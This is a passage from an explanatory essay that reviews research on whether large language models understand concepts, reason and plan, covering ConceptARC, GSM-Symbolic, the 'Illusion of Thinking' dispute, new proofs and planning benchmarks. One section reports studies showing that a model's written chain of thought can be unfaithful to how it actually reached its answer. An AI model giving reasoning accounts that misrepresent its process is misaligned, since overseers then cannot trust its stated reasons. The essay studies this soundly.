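
*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to the doubling, though it wrongly halves the generation and editing figures as well. Its other objections are more serious. Students often memorise a definition that they can't apply, so a correct definition may not be a keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues also did not give the tasks to people. Their argument depends on how people fail, but they offer only examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept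 supposedly wouldn't make. The post's author still suspects that people would fail less often than the models did.

Some of the tasks also require other skills. Writing a haiku involves counting syllables, which is awkward for a system that takes in text as tokens. The study also counted a model as wrong when its answer differed from the experts' judgment of whether a Reddit post showed a psychological bias.

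A further test avoids some of these problems. The researchers asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether its answer was an example. GPT-4o's responses conflicted about 32% of the time, compared with less than 2% for the reasoning model o3-mini and about 2% for DeepSeek-R1. This large difference suggests that much of the incoherence was a weakness of particular models. But for reasons that are unclear, o3-mini did no better than average on another automated test, in which models wrote new questions, answered them and graded their own answers.

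Similar gaps still turn up in newer models. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports a test in which models judged definitions that researchers had deliberately spoiled. In 69 of them, every model missed the problem. One was a definition of a conversational system with the words "between the user and the system" removed, and according to the paper, people would also find such omissions hard to spot. In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 approved an incomplete definition even though it supplied the missing part in its written reasoning. A careless human reader who knew the term well might do the same, so the mistake is poor evidence that the model lacked the concept.

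### Right answers from unintended rules

A model can also solve a puzzle without having the concept the puzzle was meant to test. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. In each puzzle, the solver looks at a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ConceptARC is a simpler set built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) found a large gap between GPT-4 and people on these puzzles.

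Two years later the gap in scores had closed. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three reasoning models 480 ConceptARC tasks, with the grids written out as numbers. OpenAI's o3 got 77% right, or 76% when it could also run programs. People who saw the tasks as pictures got 73%.

The researchers, who included Melanie Mitchell, also asked for the rule behind each answer. They sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that were wrong. In one puzzle the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size and then by the number that encoded their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the examples, but the colour numbers were arbitrary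 labels, and it gave the wrong answer on the new grid.

About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. The figure was also about 27% for Gemini and about 19% for Claude Sonnet 4, against 7% for people. That is fairly good evidence that the models more often relied on something other than the intended concept, but there are several reasons to be cautious:

- About 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those had been unintended, the human figure would be about 26%, nearly the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but some of them probably were.
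- People saw pictures and had no colour numbers to be distracted by. Nobody has tested whether people given the numbers would use them too.
- A stated rule may not be how the model found its answer. In over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked, the answer followed from the rule, which shows that the two were consistent but not that one produced the other.

Grid scores overstated the models' grasp of the concepts in the text version but understated it when the models saw pictures. With tools, o3 produced the right grid in only 29% of picture tasks but stated the intended rule in 40%.

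*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) combined this approach with that of the Potemkin study and applied it to newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Besides solving an ARC puzzle in the normal way, a model had to write a program for the rule, judge whether five more pairs of grids followed it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. On 400 public puzzles, the five models solved 63% to 89% in the normal way but passed all five other tasks on only 21% to 58%. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five on 1% to 8%.

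Those last figures exaggerate small weaknesses, as in the exercise with ten additions, because the test counts only if every part is right. The researchers therefore checked whether different tasks exposed more failures than repeating a single task. On 20 puzzles where GPT-5.4 had already passed everything, five different tasks exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, while five repeats of one task did so in 20.2%. Without the task of inventing a new pair, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. So for that model, on those puzzles, the failures seem to have come mostly from unreliability, with little sign of a gap between knowing a rule in one form and using it in another.

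Beger and colleagues also report that models frequently contradicted rules they had written correctly. When the program was right and the answer to another task was wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time on the public puzzles. But a wrong answer nearly always has to contradict a correct program, so the figure is low mostly because of which cases they counted. It still rules out the possibility that the model was consistently applying a different rule.

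Like the Potemkin study, the paper lacks a proper human comparison. A few members of the team tried the new puzzles in the normal way, but the paper reports no human scores on the five other tasks. Most of the models also ran at low reasoning effort, and stronger models have appeared since.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested reliability more directly. They generated 1,600 new ConceptARC puzzles, each with ten test grids, and gave them to models whose weights anyone can download. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. If its successes had been spread at random, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of the puzzles, so it evidently could apply some of the rules reliably and many others only some of the time. It did best on "center" (83%) and worst on "count"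 (33%) and "same and different" (36%). The model is fairly small, so its scores are weak evidence about the strongest systems.

### Concepts inside the network

Researchers can test for representation directly by looking inside a model for features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to something recognisable, such as smallness or the French language. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude model used some of the same features for the same idea in English, French and Chinese. A feature that responds to "small", "petit" and "小" can't just be detecting one string of characters.

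The researchers then altered the features. According to a review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the paper describing the work, they could separately change the operation, the word it applied to and the language. For example, if the model is completing a sentence that asks for the opposite of "small" and researchers swap the feature for opposites with one for synonyms, the model gives a word that means small. They can also replace the feature for "small" with one for "hot", or change the language of the answer. Changing from opposite to synonym took about the same strength of intervention in each language, as one would expect if all the languages shared the feature.

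*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports similar results from other models. Altering a small set of features in the last layers of the network changed the language of the output. The researchers also trained models on different mixtures of languages, and shared representations formed even when no language dominated, so the sharing doesn't come only from translating everything into English.

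The interventions matter more than the discovery of the features because they test whether the model relies on them. Mondorf and colleagues also examined how Qwen3.5-27B represented their puzzles. Puzzles that called for the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, tended to have similar representations even when they looked quite different. On a measure where 50% means no grouping, the representations scored 73% for operations but only 65% for the concepts that ConceptARC is built around. However, the researchers did not alter these representations, and they acknowledge that the model may not rely on them. The features in Claude passed that test, as have representations of the board in models trained on game moves.

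Responding to evidence of this kind in 2020, Bender and Koller accepted that a network's internal states capture similarity of meaning but called this a weak reflection of actual meaning. The newer features do more than record similarity, because researchers can swap an operation or its object and get the appropriate new answer. This is closer to the sensitivity to combination that conceptual role theories require. However, the experiments cover only a handful of simple ideas and are still far from showing that models have the rich causal concepts that Mitchell and Krakauer described.

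### Which disputes have closed

New evidence has made it unreasonable to doubt that LLMs can sort, produce and apply a wide range of concepts correctly, including in puzzles they have not seen before. It is still unclear whether they do so as dependably as a person who has the concept. Much of that uncertainty remains because nobody has given enough people the same tests, which would be easy to do.

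Evidence has also settled that LLMs represent at least some concepts internally and that their answers depend on these representations. How many concepts this holds for, and how much causal knowledge the representations contain, are ordinary research questions that further experiments should help answer.

The dispute over reference remains open because philosophers still disagree about premise 1, and none of the experiments gives either side a reason to change its mind. Outside philosophy, attention has largely shifted to other questions. Developers moved on from the purely text-trained systems that the octopus stood for, and researchers such as Ellie Pavlick argued that the useful question was what structure a model's representations have. This shift was probably good for research, but it doesn't answer Bender and Koller's argument. Someone who thinks that meaning lies in relations among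 concepts can count a shared feature for "small" as a piece of meaning, while someone who accepts premise 1 will regard it as more form.

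## Reasoning

Suppose someone asks a model whether a train that leaves at 9:40 and takes 85 minutes will arrive by 11:00. The model writes that the first 20 minutes take the train to 10:00 and the other 65 to 11:05, so it will be late. The model has reasoned by the everyday definition, which Quanta Magazine uses, because it reached a sound conclusion through steps that follow from one another. Anyone can check this by reading the answer.

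Many researchers want more than a correct answer before they say that a model reasons. Some say that it must apply rules whatever the content, so a model that can work out whether a train will be late should do just as well with different times, with a bus instead of a train, or with an irrelevant remark about the colour of the carriages. To test that, they need many versions of the question. Others say that the written steps must have caused the answer. If a researcher changes a 65 in the model's working to 55, so that the train would be on time, the model's answer should change too. If the answer is still that the train will be late, it didn't come from the written steps.

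A model could reason by the everyday definition and fail to by both of the stricter ones.

### What would count as evidence

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026), a guide for researchers, defines reasoning as a search for intermediate ideas that connect a question to its answer. Starting from a question x, the system produces a state s₁ = f₁(x), then s₂ = f₂(s₁), and so on, until a check H(x, sₖ) shows that it has reached the goal. Both the next step and the moment to stop depend on what the system has found so far. Looking for lost keys is a search in this sense, unlike reciting the alphabet.

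Under this definition, written steps matter a lot for LLMs because one pass through the network does a fixed amount of computing and so can't carry out a search of unlimited length. When the model writes its steps down, each new pass can read what earlier passes wrote and continue from there.

Nwadike and colleagues rank evidence by how closely testers examined the model's reasoning steps. A benchmark score shows only that the model did the task, since it may have remembered the answer or guessed it from word associations. Publishing the model's steps adds little unless somebody checks them. For a stronger claim, testers should report what share of the steps is valid and what share of the solutions is valid throughout. If a model writes two ten-step solutions and one step is wrong, 95% of its steps are valid but only 50% of its solutions are. Nwadike and colleagues also recommend altering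 steps that ought to matter, to see whether the answer changes as it should, and limiting the number of steps, to see whether harder questions need more.

*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) argues that LLMs do not reason, and it is harder to say what evidence would satisfy Højer that they do. Højer summarises the usual definitions of reasoning as thinking about something in a logical and systematic way. An LLM, by contrast, is a function that takes a text and gives a probability for each possible next token. Its training rewards it for matching the statistics of text, and nothing in its design forces it to obey logic. On this view, any logic in its output is a regularity it picked up from the data.

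Højer proposes two measurements. If t rewords a text x without changing its logic, the probabilities κ(· | x) and κ(· | t(x)) should differ by at most a small ε. If y follows from x by some logical rule, κ(y | x) should be at least 1 − δ, for a small δ. The second measurement is flawed because several conclusions often follow from the same premises, and they can't all have a probability near 1. Højer says that good results on either measurement would show only that the model is stable. To be convinced, a critic who takes this position would presumably need evidence that logical rules are built into the model or its training, and no test score could provide that.

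This argument seems to prove too much. Højer describes an LLM as a Markov process, which means its next state depends only on its current one. But the same is true of a computer running a program that proves theorems. Keller replied to a similar argument about understanding that the process that shaped a system doesn't determine what the system can do, and that reply also applies here.

### School arithmetic with the details changed

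*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of whether models apply rules regardless of content. The researchers, most of them at Apple, turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions. A model should do about as well on the new versions if it had learned the method, but worse if it had memorised the published questions.

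GSM-Symbolic reports that 21 of the 25 models did better on the original GSM8K questions than they typically did on new versions of them. Google's small model Gemma2-9B fell from 87% to 79%, but GPT-4o only fell from 95.0% to 94.9%. Changing the numbers in a question lowered scores more than changing the names.

Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected that this analysis treated the score on the original 100 questions as exact, even though a different 100 would have given a somewhat different score. A later version of the paper concedes that the drops are not statistically significant if one accepts that objection.

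Mirzadeh and colleagues also thought it revealing that a model's score varied from one set of 100 variants to the next. For Gemma2-9B, the standard deviation was 3.0 points. But if a model had a 79% chance of getting each question right, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of √(0.79 × 0.21 / 100), or about 4.1 points. So the variation shows that the model was unreliable, which was already clear from its average, and gives no reason to think that particular names or numbers caused its errors.

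Making the questions longer had a larger effect. One template is about the price of a phone call that gets cheaper after ten minutes, and the longer versions add a second price cut and then a discount on large bills. Adding two clauses to the questions lowered the accuracy of Microsoft's small model Phi-3-mini from 81% to 38% and that of GPT-4o from 95% to 88%. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, stayed at about 93% or above.

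The most damaging result came from adding clauses that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of them are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, but the reasoning model o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. GPT-4o scored 63% on questions of this kind, o1-preview 77% and Phi-3-mini 18%. Some models did no better after seeing eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause.

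This is good evidence that the models of 2024 often failed to work out which facts mattered. It is much weaker evidence for the paper's hypothesis that LLMs can't reason logically and only imitate steps from their training data. People might also get some of these questions wrong. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins if the buyer plans to donate a few of each, and a pupil could reasonably assume that the donation mattered. Mirzadeh and colleagues contrast the models with a schoolchild who really understands mathematics, but they give no scores for schoolchildren.

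Newer models still make mistakes like these. According to *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, GPT-5.5 Pro regularly got one GSM8K question wrong in May 2026. The author calls it something of a trick question that people also get wrong, and compares such mistakes to human cognitive biases. The author's impression is that these mistakes are getting harder to find.

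### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

In June 2025 another team at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which drew far more attention. The team gave reasoning models four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved jumping checkers and stacking blocks.

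The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had to list every move, and a program checked the list. On the smallest puzzles, ordinary LLMs did at least as well as reasoning models. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, both kinds scored about zero. Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks nearly every time but failed with around eight.

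Two details made the result more striking. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models wrote shorter chains of steps, although they had plenty of room left for longer ones. They also failed at about the same size when Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *A knockout blow for LLMs*, published by Communications of the ACM, that the Apple reasoning paper showed a weakness he had been describing for years. The software developer Willison (2025) was less impressed. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, he called it a more thorough version of the many trick questions that already exposed failings in LLMs.

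Within days, Lawsen (2025) published the most discussed reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which argued that the results mostly reflected flaws in the experiment's design. Lawsen ran the tests, and the model Claude Opus did most of the writing.

One of these supposed flaws was the limit on output. Writing down a move takes about 10 tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks but not for 13. Shojaee and colleagues had used stacks of more than 12 disks but later dropped them. But the models were already failing at eight disks, which need only about 2,550 tokens. An earlier draft of Lawsen's reply put the limit at about seven disks because it assumed that the models rewrote the whole list of moves at every step. Lawsen corrected the calculation after commenters pointed out that the models don't do this. In the corrected reply, Lawsen instead says that models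 stop early because they judge the full list too long, and quotes output in which one model gives this reason.

Shojaee and colleagues answered that the first wrong move came long before the end, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. That seems decisive against Lawsen's explanation, at least for those attempts, since a model that stops to save space leaves its list unfinished but doesn't make a wrong move. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues tested the explanation directly in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so no single answer had to be long. The model still began to fail at around eight disks.

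Claude's scores fell much more steeply as the puzzle grew than a constant rate of slips would predict, so its slips must have become more frequent. The models may know the method and slip now and then, and small slips add up over a long list, as in the exercise with ten additions. But a model that solves five disks 95% of the time and has the same chance of a slip on every move should solve eight disks about 66% of the time (0.95 raised to the power 255/31).

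*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) fitted a curve for how small errors build up over a long task. It asked models for only the first part of the solution to a puzzle with a stack of ten disks, labelled in random order so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy fell along the curve as that part got longer. The paper concludes that accuracy fell because small random errors accumulated, and that the models' reasoning is intact.

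Whether losing track during a long problem is a failure to reason depends on the definition of reasoning. Someone who loses track halfway through a long multiplication still understands multiplication, but if reasoning means applying rules reliably, they have failed to reason.

Lawsen's second objection was correct. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, and Shojaee and colleagues had marked models as failing for not solving these cases. The revised paper leaves them out and adds that the models mostly failed from three pairs on, although the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve.

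That defence holds for the models they tested, but not for reasoning models in general. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the three-pair puzzle. It also moved 100 pairs across with a boat for four, but this is easier than it sounds, because two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and they can repeat this until everyone is across. Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

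Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Nearly all the programs were correct, though Lawsen admits there were too few trials for proper statistics. This is weak evidence, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses and the models had probably seen many such programs. Shojaee and colleagues make the same point, comparing themselves to a teacher who makes students do integrals by hand to find out whether they understand integration.

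Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) avoided that problem in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* by testing models on a hidden formula built from random terms, which no model can have seen before. At each step, the model receives the terms found so far and some new data. It has to work out what the known terms contribute to the data, remove that contribution and identify the next term. Without tools, the models' accuracy fell as the number of known terms grew and eventually collapsed, sooner in small models than in leading ones. Accuracy did not collapse when the models could write and run code.

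So the collapse is real and isn't limited to the Tower of Hanoi. It seems to affect long, exact computations that the model has to carry out in its own text. People will say the system can do these computations if they count the code as part of it, but not if they count only the network.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the problem came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have it. He gave no figures, but agreed that repeating the experiments would be interesting.

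### New proofs

A month after the Apple paper appeared, reasoning models reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the world's best school-age mathematicians write full proofs. Epoch AI reports that the official judges graded the AI solutions by the same criteria as the human ones. The result was much stronger evidence of reasoning than a score on GSM8K, because the problems were new and the judges marked the argument as well as the conclusion. Marcus, the critic who had welcomed the Apple paper, wrote with Ernest Davis that even very successful mathematicians may keep such a medal on their CVs all their lives.

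High scores on ordinary benchmarks had been less persuasive. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) examined 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to evaluate their models. At least one model had scored 80% or more on 27 of them, and most of the other 25 dated from 2025. They point out that this pattern alone doesn't show whether models had learned to reason or had seen the questions during training.

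The same doubt applies, though less strongly, to any benchmark whose answers someone has already worked out. A sceptic can still suspect that the answers leaked, however hard the questions are. Epoch AI has therefore compiled FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve, but whose solutions a program can check.

In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine also reports that Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to rediscover or improve the solutions to 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. The rediscovered solutions are weaker evidence than the improved ones, because they could have been in a model's training data.

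A few famous successes could mislead, because companies announce the problems their models solve and rarely mention the rest. A fixed list of problems, such as Epoch AI's, also shows the failures.

The contamination objection is that the model may have read the answer. It doesn't apply to a checked proof of an open problem, because there was no answer to read. Luck is not a plausible explanation either, because every step of a long proof has to follow from what came before. The check also doesn't depend on how the model found the proof. A computer proof checker such as Lean, which Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus relies on, accepts or rejects each step by fixed rules, but people still have to make sure that the theorem it checked is the one they care about.

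A sceptic can make several replies:

- The model may have found a forgotten solution in an obscure paper. This does happen with minor problems, but it is very unlikely for one that thousands of mathematicians have tried to solve.
- People may have supplied the important ideas. That has to be checked case by case, and a result "found with AI" can mean many things.
- The model may have stitched together techniques from its training data. It probably did, but mathematicians also build proofs from known techniques, and putting them together in a new and valid way is what the everyday definition calls reasoning.

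People can reasonably disagree about how likely a system that can't reason is to pass an ordinary benchmark. But it is hard to defend giving such a system more than a tiny chance of producing a new and correct solution to a famous open problem.

Quanta Magazine found in mid-2026 that nobody denied that reasoning models produce significant and accurate results. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, one of the most persistent critics of claims about AI reasoning, said of the unit distance result that "we are in wondrous times". Koplow and colleagues, whose experiment shows models' performance collapsing, still cite reported solutions to previously unsolved problems as a sign that reasoning models can go beyond their training data to some extent.

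So it is settled that models can produce valid new chains of inference, in the sense that the evidence leaves no other defensible answer. They may not do so reliably, though. A model that solves a famous open problem may still get a simple word problem about counting kiwis wrong, by subtracting the ones described as small.

### Whether the written steps produced the answer

A proof can be correct even if the model's account of how it found the proof is wrong. Researchers call a reasoning model's written steps its chain of thought, and they call the chain faithful if it reflects what the model actually relied on. A chain can be faithful but invalid if the model relied on a bad step, or valid but unfaithful if every step is sound but the model reached its answer another way.

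Kambhampati suspects that chains of thought are often unfaithful. His working hypothesis is that a reasoning model does "approximate retrieval" from its training data, a process he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. He thinks the chain helps the way mumbling to yourself can jog your memory, and that the particular words hardly matter. In 2025 his laboratory replaced a model's correct chains with wrong or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. In 2024 researchers at New York University showed that strings of dots could sometimes replace a written chain, even though reading the dots reveals nothing about what the model computed while producing them.

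In a 2025 experiment, researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, measured how much each step in a model's chain of reasoning affected its final answer, according to Quanta Magazine. They gave benchmark math questions to leading reasoning models with openly available weights. Between 30% and 60% of the steps had minimal causal effect on the answer, and removing half of the steps barely lowered the models' scores.

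This shows that a reader can't assume every step in a chain mattered. But by the same figures, 40% to 70% of the steps had more than a minimal effect, so the result doesn't establish that the chains were mostly for show. Some of the other steps may have been real but redundant work, such as checking a solution by a second method, which can be deleted without changing the answer. The models may also have found many of the questions easy enough to answer with few steps or none, which would not be true of a research problem. It would be useful to know whether the share of steps with minimal effect falls as the questions get harder.

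Researchers also disagree about how to test for faithfulness. Some experiments slip a hint into the question and check whether the chain mentions it. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, whom Nwadike and colleagues cite, argue that this demands too much. A chain may leave out the hint and still be part of how the model got from the hint to the answer, just as a person's explanation can be honest but incomplete. Nwadike and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure faithfulness and try to improve it rather than dismiss written reasoning because it is imperfect.

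Training may not by itself make a model's chain of thought faithful. Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers, and a correct answer earns the same reward whether or not the chain describes how the model reached it. Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and Anthropic, doubts that this encourages faithful chains.

None of this affects whether a theorem is true when a computer has checked the proof. It matters more when nobody can easily check the answer, as with a diagnosis or a legal opinion, because the reader may have little besides the stated reasons to judge it by. Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that people need right answers for the right reasons if they are to trust these systems.

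The models that found the new proofs are the hardest to study. When Quanta Magazine asked how the unit distance proof came about, Bubeck said that the model reasons as a human would and that anyone can read its chain of thought. But OpenAI had released only a summary, which two human experts rewrote with the help of another model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all keep their reasoning models' raw chains of thought private, so outside researchers can't change a step and see whether the conclusion changes. They have to run such experiments on weaker, open models, and the results may not apply to the stronger ones.

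## Planning

Researchers in automated planning, a field decades older than LLMs, define "plan" narrowly enough that a program can check a plan whatever method produced it, just as it can check a formal proof. A planning task consists of a start state, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must be true before it is possible, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start state to the goal, with each action's preconditions met when it is taken.

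Much of everyday planning falls outside this definition. Someone planning a wedding has to think of what needs doing, while a planning task lists the available actions and requires only combining them so that no step interferes with another. Subbarao Kambhampati, a critic of claims about AI reasoning, complained in a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM that many papers credited LLMs with planning when the models had only supplied general knowledge. A model's wedding plan can look fine to readers who never try to carry it out, even if its steps interfere with each other.

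### A task with three blocks

The standard example is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time and can only lift a block with nothing on top. Suppose C is on A, while A and B are on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Clearing A and putting it on B achieves half the goal but covers B, which still has to go onto C. The shortest plan therefore builds the tower from the bottom, in six actions. The last column gives the same plan with a random string in place of every name.

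| Step | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | wio5 h7vt p2kd |
| 2 | Put C on the table | kip9 h7vt |
| 3 | Pick up B | u64y m3xz |
| 4 | Stack B on C | j4gv m3xz h7vt |
| 5 | Pick up A | u64y p2kd |
| 6 | Stack A on B | j4gv p2kd m3xz |

The solver still gets all the rules. For instance, "wio5 X Y" is possible only if "b6e9 X Y", "tv30 X" and "cql4" are true. In ordinary words, the hand can unstack X from Y only if X is on Y, nothing is on X and the hand is empty.

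An LLM's training data includes a great deal of text about stacking things, so it might produce a plausible plan from familiar phrases without working out what each action does. Renaming removes those phrases without changing the problem. Conventional planners, programs that search through possible sequences of actions, do equally well with or without renaming. Drew McDermott introduced renamed tasks to the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing planners did not depend on particular subjects.

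A small drop in accuracy after renaming the terms in a planning problem would not show that a model can't plan, because meaningful names also help a solver keep track of the problem. A collapse in accuracy would be much harder to explain this way.

### The sceptical case

Kambhampati's group began testing LLMs on planning tasks in the summer of 2022, when most claims about the models' planning rested on anecdotes. The group turned its tests into a public benchmark, which *PlanBench* (2022) offered as "a useful marker of progress" in planning and reasoning.

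In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 600 Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks, and it solved 210. They then replaced the names of actions and conditions with misleading words, so that "unstack" became "feast" and an empty hand became "harmony". GPT-4 solved one task. When the names were random strings, it solved none, or 12 if the prompt included a solved example. They concluded that the models' successes probably came from pattern matching, because reasoning "should be robust to name change".

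Fifty people also attempted one task each, and 39 found a valid plan. They saw only the ordinary names, so the comparison doesn't show how much renaming would have hurt their performance.

One possible explanation for GPT-4's poor results was that it could plan but couldn't interpret the misleading words. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested this by explaining in the prompt how to translate those words back into descriptions of blocks. GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the tasks.

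The group did not name a score that would change their minds, but their 2023 work implies three conditions. The model's plans have to work when someone executes them. The model has to find those plans without help from a person who knows the answer, since that person may be steering it, as Clever Hans's questioners steered the horse. It also has to find working plans when the names used in a problem are changed.

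Kambhampati added in his column that success after extra training on planning tasks would not count, because such training only turns planning into retrieval from memory. This condition is hard to defend as it stands, because people also get better at planning by practising. In the group's own attempt at such training, GPT-3 got only 122 of the 600 right after training on 1,000 solved tasks.

OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and Valmeekam and colleagues tested it within a week. o1 solved 98% of the ordinary tasks, 53% of those with misleading words and 37% of those with random strings. The group called this a "quantum improvement". They then tried 110 larger tasks that needed at least 20 steps, and o1 solved 24%. When they altered 100 tasks to make the goal unreachable, o1 recognised 27 as impossible and produced a complete, necessarily wrong plan for 54.

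Valmeekam and colleagues also argued that tests of reasoning models should take account of efficiency, cost and guarantees. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved every task in the main sets in about a quarter of a second, at almost no cost, while o1 cost about $42 per 100 tasks. That is a good reason not to use o1 for Blocksworld, but it has little bearing on whether o1 can plan, since people can plan and are also slower than Fast Downward.

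### Tasks from a planning competition

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, published in November 2025 and revised in 2026 to add newer models. All three study automated planning, and Corrêa and Seipp helped write Scorpion Maidu, one of the conventional planners in the comparison, so they had little reason to favour the LLMs.

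Corrêa and colleagues took eight domains, or types of problem, from the 2023 International Planning Competition. In one, an elevator has to deliver its passengers, and in another, called Childsnack, someone has to make sandwiches and serve them to children with allergies. To reduce the risk of contamination, they generated 45 new tasks in each domain, 360 in all. The standard PlanBench tasks have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. The new Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some plans had more than 1,000 steps.

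Each model got one attempt per task and no tools, so this tested the network without help from code. A program called VAL checked every plan. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per task. DecStar and Scorpion Maidu had each won a track of the 2023 competition, and LAMA is an older planner that researchers often use as a baseline.

| System | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
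|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Scorpion Maidu depends on the choice of domains. It did better in four domains, including Childsnack (44 tasks to 23), and worse in the other four. Without Childsnack, Scorpion Maidu would have led by 211 to 201. But a model doesn't have to beat the best planners to show that it can plan, and nobody would deny that a program with LAMA's score can plan.

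The plans were also long. Several had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 found one with 1,729 for the elevator.

The results with random names matter most because the sceptics used that test themselves. With random names, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks and DeepSeek-R1 about two-fifths fewer, so both seem to have relied a good deal on the meaning of the words. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer. It wrote much longer chains of thought for the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, so the drop might have been even smaller with a higher limit.

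Gemini's chains of thought show that it often recognised a domain despite the disguise. It consistently identified Blocksworld, a floor-painting domain, a delivery domain and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban from the structure of the rules alone, so a sceptic could object that it may have remembered how to solve such problems. It never identified the other four domains. If recognition explained its success, its score should have dropped much more in those four, but it dropped by seven in both groups, from 141 to 134 in the domains it didn't recognise and from 104 to 97 in the ones it did. This is fairly strong evidence against the objection, though a model might recognise a domain without writing its name down.

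Conventional planners still have large practical advantages over LLMs. They ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory and typically finished within seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB. An LLM's plan is also not guaranteed to be valid, and an LLM may fail to find a plan even when one exists.

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any plan that worked, so success in their tests does not guarantee that a plan is as short as possible. In Blocksworld, Gemini often took every tower apart and rebuilt from the table, which works but can waste many steps. The researchers say conventional planners still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find a shortest plan.

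### One ability or two

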